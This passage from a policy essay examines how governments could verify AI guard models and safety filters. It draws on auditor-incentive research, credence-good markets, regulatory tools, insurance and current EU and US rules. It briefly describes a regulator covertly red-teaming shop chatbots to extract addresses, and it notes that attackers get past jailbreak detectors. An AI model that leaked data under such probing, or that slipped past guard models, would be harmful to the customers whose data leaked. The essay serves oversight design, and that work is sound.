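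Stout is right about this, and Hadfield and Clark say much the same about public capacity. It weakens the hope that private verifiers will spare the government the work. But the government would need many of the same powers to inspect AI companies itself, so this isn't a reason to do without verifiers. Stout would rather target dangerous capabilities and control who can use them, perhaps with identity checks like those banks make. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers is an example. Identity checks don't help with the shop's leaked addresses, though, because the shop's customers are ordinary people.

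### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports good experimental evidence on what happens when the audited company stops choosing and paying the auditor. The evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required many polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant hired and paid. Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly split 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things together:

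- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over the money
- independent technical staff measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit, which the paper calls a back-check
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard.

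The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the drop. For the module market, this drop is the most important result, because it means that honest reports changed what companies did. The reports had this effect because the regulator could punish plants that broke the limits.

#### What carries over to AI

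The administrative changes would be easy to copy. A public body could collect a fee from every vendor that wants a certificate, choose the laboratory by lottery, and pay the laboratory itself. A second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the tests. This would be simpler than remeasuring smoke, which changes from day to day, because a laboratory can store the exact version of a guard and the exact messages it received. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is a weak form of back-check, because it would happen only when an official asked for it, and the developer would still pick its own IVO.

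The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke and chose to lie about it, but an honest tester of a guard model may still miss an attack that nobody has thought of. The reform should therefore work well against the lemon problem described earlier, but do little about the silver-bullet problem. A back-check that only repeats the first laboratory's tests would miss the same attacks, so the second laboratory should write some attacks of its own.

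Pollution limits were also numbers that everyone had to accept. For a filter meant to catch insults or bad legal advice, somebody would have to define what counts as a miss before auditors could report on it honestly. If experts are scarce, random assignment might also give a laboratory that knows only text filters the job of checking a monitor for coding agents. It would be better to choose at random among the qualified laboratories, if there are enough of them.

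The experiment changed everything at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part, such as central payment, shouldn't expect the full effect.

### How to pay for careful audits

Gujarat combined a fixed fee with checks on the auditor's work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason to think this combination is better than two more obvious ways to spend the money.

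In one model, a government wants auditors to invest in good methods for testing AI companies, but it can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more than it earns in fees. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless auditor never does. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. In the important case, companies develop AI safely under a careful auditor and unsafely under a careless one.

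The government has 1.2 units to spend per company audited.

| How the government pays | Careful auditor's net gain | Careless auditor's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, taken back if it missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment fails because a careless auditor collects it too, without spending any of it on checks. A bounty for each problem caught fails because companies behave well when a careful auditor is watching, so the auditor finds nothing and earns nothing. The auditor then gives up, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

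The last row is what Bova and colleagues call a "Vigilant Incentive". To deter carelessness, the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any it learns has missed something. A careful auditor earns more than a careless one only under this arrangement. In simulations where auditors copy whichever peers earn the most, the bounty had little effect, while the vigilant payment led many, but not all, auditors to become careful. Mixing the two did worse than the vigilant payment alone.

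The payoffs in the table assume that the government learns about every miss. If it learns of only a share *m*, a careless auditor expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − *m*). Being careful then pays better only if 1.2 × *m* is more than 1, which means the government must discover more than about 83% of misses. If it discovers only 20%, the payment has to be above 5 units instead of 1.2. Good incident reporting therefore lets the government pay much less for honest audits.

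The scheme can also start slowly. In the model, if companies are unsafe no matter who audits them, a careful auditor keeps the payment only 36% of the time and loses money. And very effective auditors can hold companies back even when the technology carries little risk.

This result doesn't rule out Grigg's suggestion of paying people who break security products. In the model, unsafe behaviour is a choice that companies stop making when they are watched. A hole in a jailbreak detector is usually an accident, so it remains for a bounty hunter to find however well the vendor behaves. Bounties therefore seem better suited to finding holes in modules, and vigilant payments seem better suited to auditing how companies behave.

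### Why a better guard may never reach the market

Honest certificates help only buyers who can use them. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies a market where many buyers can't. A credence good's quality is something the buyer can't judge even after using it, as with a repair to a car part the owner never sees. The paper's model covers AI services in general, but it fits guard models at least as well.

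Two vendors each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality product. The high-quality product is expensive to develop, costs more to run and is slower. The vendor with the better product can buy a certificate, which is always accurate, but only some buyers understand it. The rest see only the price and the speed.

Suppose a better guard would save each customer $10 a year, costs $2 more to run, and causes delays that a customer would pay $1 to avoid. It is worth $7 more per customer than the ordinary guard, before development costs. If 20% of buyers understand the certificate, then the average buyer sees

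0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1

of extra value. That is less than the extra $2 running cost, so no vendor offers the better guard, even if developing it costs nothing. The share of buyers who understand has to pass 30% before it can pay at all.

Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both vendors sell the weak product, although customers would be better off if at least one sold the strong one. Unlike in Akerlof's market for lemons, nobody lies or hides anything, but too few people understand what the better vendor truthfully tells them.

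They compare three remedies, which work in different ways.

Certification, through a simpler label or a standard test that makes products easy to compare, might raise the share of buyers who understand the products from 20% to 50%. The average buyer would then see $4 of extra value, enough to cover the running cost and pay for some development. The accuracy badges in the earlier experiment were labels of this kind.

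A minimum standard bans the weak product, so it doesn't matter what buyers understand. With these numbers, the ban is worth having if the two vendors' combined development costs are less than $7 per customer. Zhang and colleagues favour such standards where mistakes are nearly always serious, as in medicine. A standard would be clumsy for guard models in general, because a poetry website and a bank would have to buy the same protection.

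Liability makes weak guards more expensive for vendors to sell. If the weak guard exposes its vendor to more than $1 per customer in extra expected damages, the better guard becomes cheaper overall for the vendor, even if only 20% of buyers are attentive, as long as it isn't too expensive to develop. Standard contracts such as HiddenLayer's currently weaken this incentive by capping the vendor's liability.

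Zhang and colleagues suggest combining liability with a safe harbor, which reduces a vendor's liability if it has passed an approved audit. In their model, the combination would probably work better than either measure alone. But the model assumes that every audit certificate is truthful. If a vendor could get a certificate for a weak guard as easily as for a strong one, the safe harbor would remove the liability that was pushing the vendor to improve. A state should therefore fix how it chooses and checks auditors before it offers a safe harbor.

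### What a regulator would have to know

Governments have other tools too, and each one requires different knowledge. A regulator that lacks it will reward the wrong modules.

| Tool | What the regulator must know | How a weak module could still do well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process rule ("install a filter and keep logs") | which practices prevent harm | the vendor supplies the practice and the paperwork without the protection |
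| Performance standard with a secret test | what counts as harm, and how to write realistic new cases | the test leaves out what attackers do |
| Liability | nothing beforehand; afterwards, a court must know who caused the harm and how much it cost | victims can't trace the harm, or the company can't pay |
| Incident reporting | what went wrong, which module was running, and how widely companies use it | companies don't notice failures or don't report them |

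A process rule is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a filter is installed. But it requires the most judgment from the regulator, who has to know in advance that the practice works. It is fairly obvious that a ceiling on refunds works, but a rule requiring a jailbreak detector could make a fashionable product mandatory and keep it mandatory after attackers have learned to get past it.

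China already has a rule that resembles a performance standard. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a developer of generative AI to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Having both limits is useful because a model can't pass by refusing everything. But developers compile the questions themselves, so they can train their models on them. The second limit is also loose. A filter that blocked 5% of ordinary messages would turn away 500 of the shop's 10,000 harmless messages every day.

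A regulator could keep its test questions secret by posing as a customer. It might open 1,000 fake accounts with online shops, each with its own address, and try to get the shops' chatbots to reveal those addresses. The vendor couldn't prepare a special version for the test, and the regulator would notice if a shop had switched its filter off. If 100 shops used the same module and each received 30 independent test messages, the regulator would have 3,000 cases, as many as the 20 shops collected by pooling theirs. It would need legal permission, and it should warn the shops that such tests happen.

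Liability doesn't require regulators to know in advance what will work, so it is attractive for a technology that changes every few months. It fails when nobody can trace the harm or when the damages exceed the company's assets. A company with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than $500,000, so it has no financial reason to prefer a module that prevents a $20 million disaster to one that prevents a $500,000 disaster. If the law puts duties only on deployers, developers may respond by doing less about safety, as in the backfiring model.

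Incident reports can show which modules fail, but only if they list the safeguards that were running. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The report would have to give the date and explain why the incident was critical. The text doesn't mention the safeguards that were running, though officials could add that requirement by regulation. Officials would also need to know how many companies use each module. If module A has 40 incidents across 1,000 companies and module B has 10 across 100, A has more incidents in total, but B has 2.5 times as many per company.

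These tools support each other. A regulator can use incident reports to choose attacks for its next secret test and to identify auditors who missed something. A regulator with little money would probably do best to start with reporting, because the other tools depend on it.

### Insurance as a record of what goes wrong

Insurers collect particularly useful incident reports, because customers who want money have a reason to describe their losses. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 similar chatbots, half with module A and half with module B, and pays 50 claims on the first group and 80 on the second. If the modules were equally good, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time. The insurer could charge less to cover chatbots with A, and a shop could compare the modules by their premiums without running any tests. The comparison would still mislead if more careful companies tend to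 choose A.

An insurer may also care about harm that its customer would ignore. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) explains this with fire insurance. Suppose fireproofing a house costs $1,000 and prevents $600 of expected damage to that house and $900 to the neighbours'. The owner won't pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street would save $1,500 in expected claims, so it would offer a discount for fireproofing. A company that insures 1,000 shops using the same guard model is in a similar position. One new attack could produce 1,000 claims in a day, which gives the insurer a reason, which no single shop has, to test the guard.

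The same fact worries insurers, because they rely on losses not all arriving together. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also reports that insurers don't know which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against ordinary cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify customers' security. If a law made every AI company buy insurance tomorrow, insurers would base premiums on guesses. They would at least start collecting data, and the data would be much better if customers had to let insurers check their safeguards.

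Losses from a catastrophe could exceed what any insurer can pay. To cover them, Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing used, adjusted for efficiency. A regulator can measure that fairly easily, but if it alone set the fee, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same as one with none. To reward good modules, the scheme would need a discount for safeguards that pass an independent test, which again raises the question of who does the testing.

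Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a similar division, with compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for harms to people and property. Easier access to insurance would be one of the rewards for taking part. The shop's filter would fall under the voluntary system, where a verifier could probably learn fastest because leaks and mistaken refunds are common enough to measure.

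### What the law requires now

No major Western law yet specifies how well a bolt-on module must work. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its heaviest duties fall on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These suppliers will have to manage their systems' risks, test the systems, and make them resistant to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. If a supplier used a guard model to help meet these duties, the guard's vendor would have to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the supplier needs. This would give some buyers the right to details that vendors now keep to themselves. Most free and open-source tools are exempt from the written-agreement requirement.

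These duties haven't begun to apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, most suppliers of hiring software and similar systems will be able to assess their own compliance. The online shop's chatbot probably isn't high-risk. The shop has to tell customers they are talking to an AI, but the act doesn't require it to install a filter or test one.

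Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have stronger duties under the act. They must test their models against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. If the Commission's evaluations include attacks on a model together with its classifiers, they could produce independent evidence, which Anthropic's own tests can't.

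In the United States, the nearest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The same article gives January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies may therefore hire their own auditors, as developers would under the FRONTIER Act, before those standards exist. The standards could still require random back-checks and tests on new attacks. If they cover only paperwork and procedures, a company could pass its audit with a guard model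 that stops very little.
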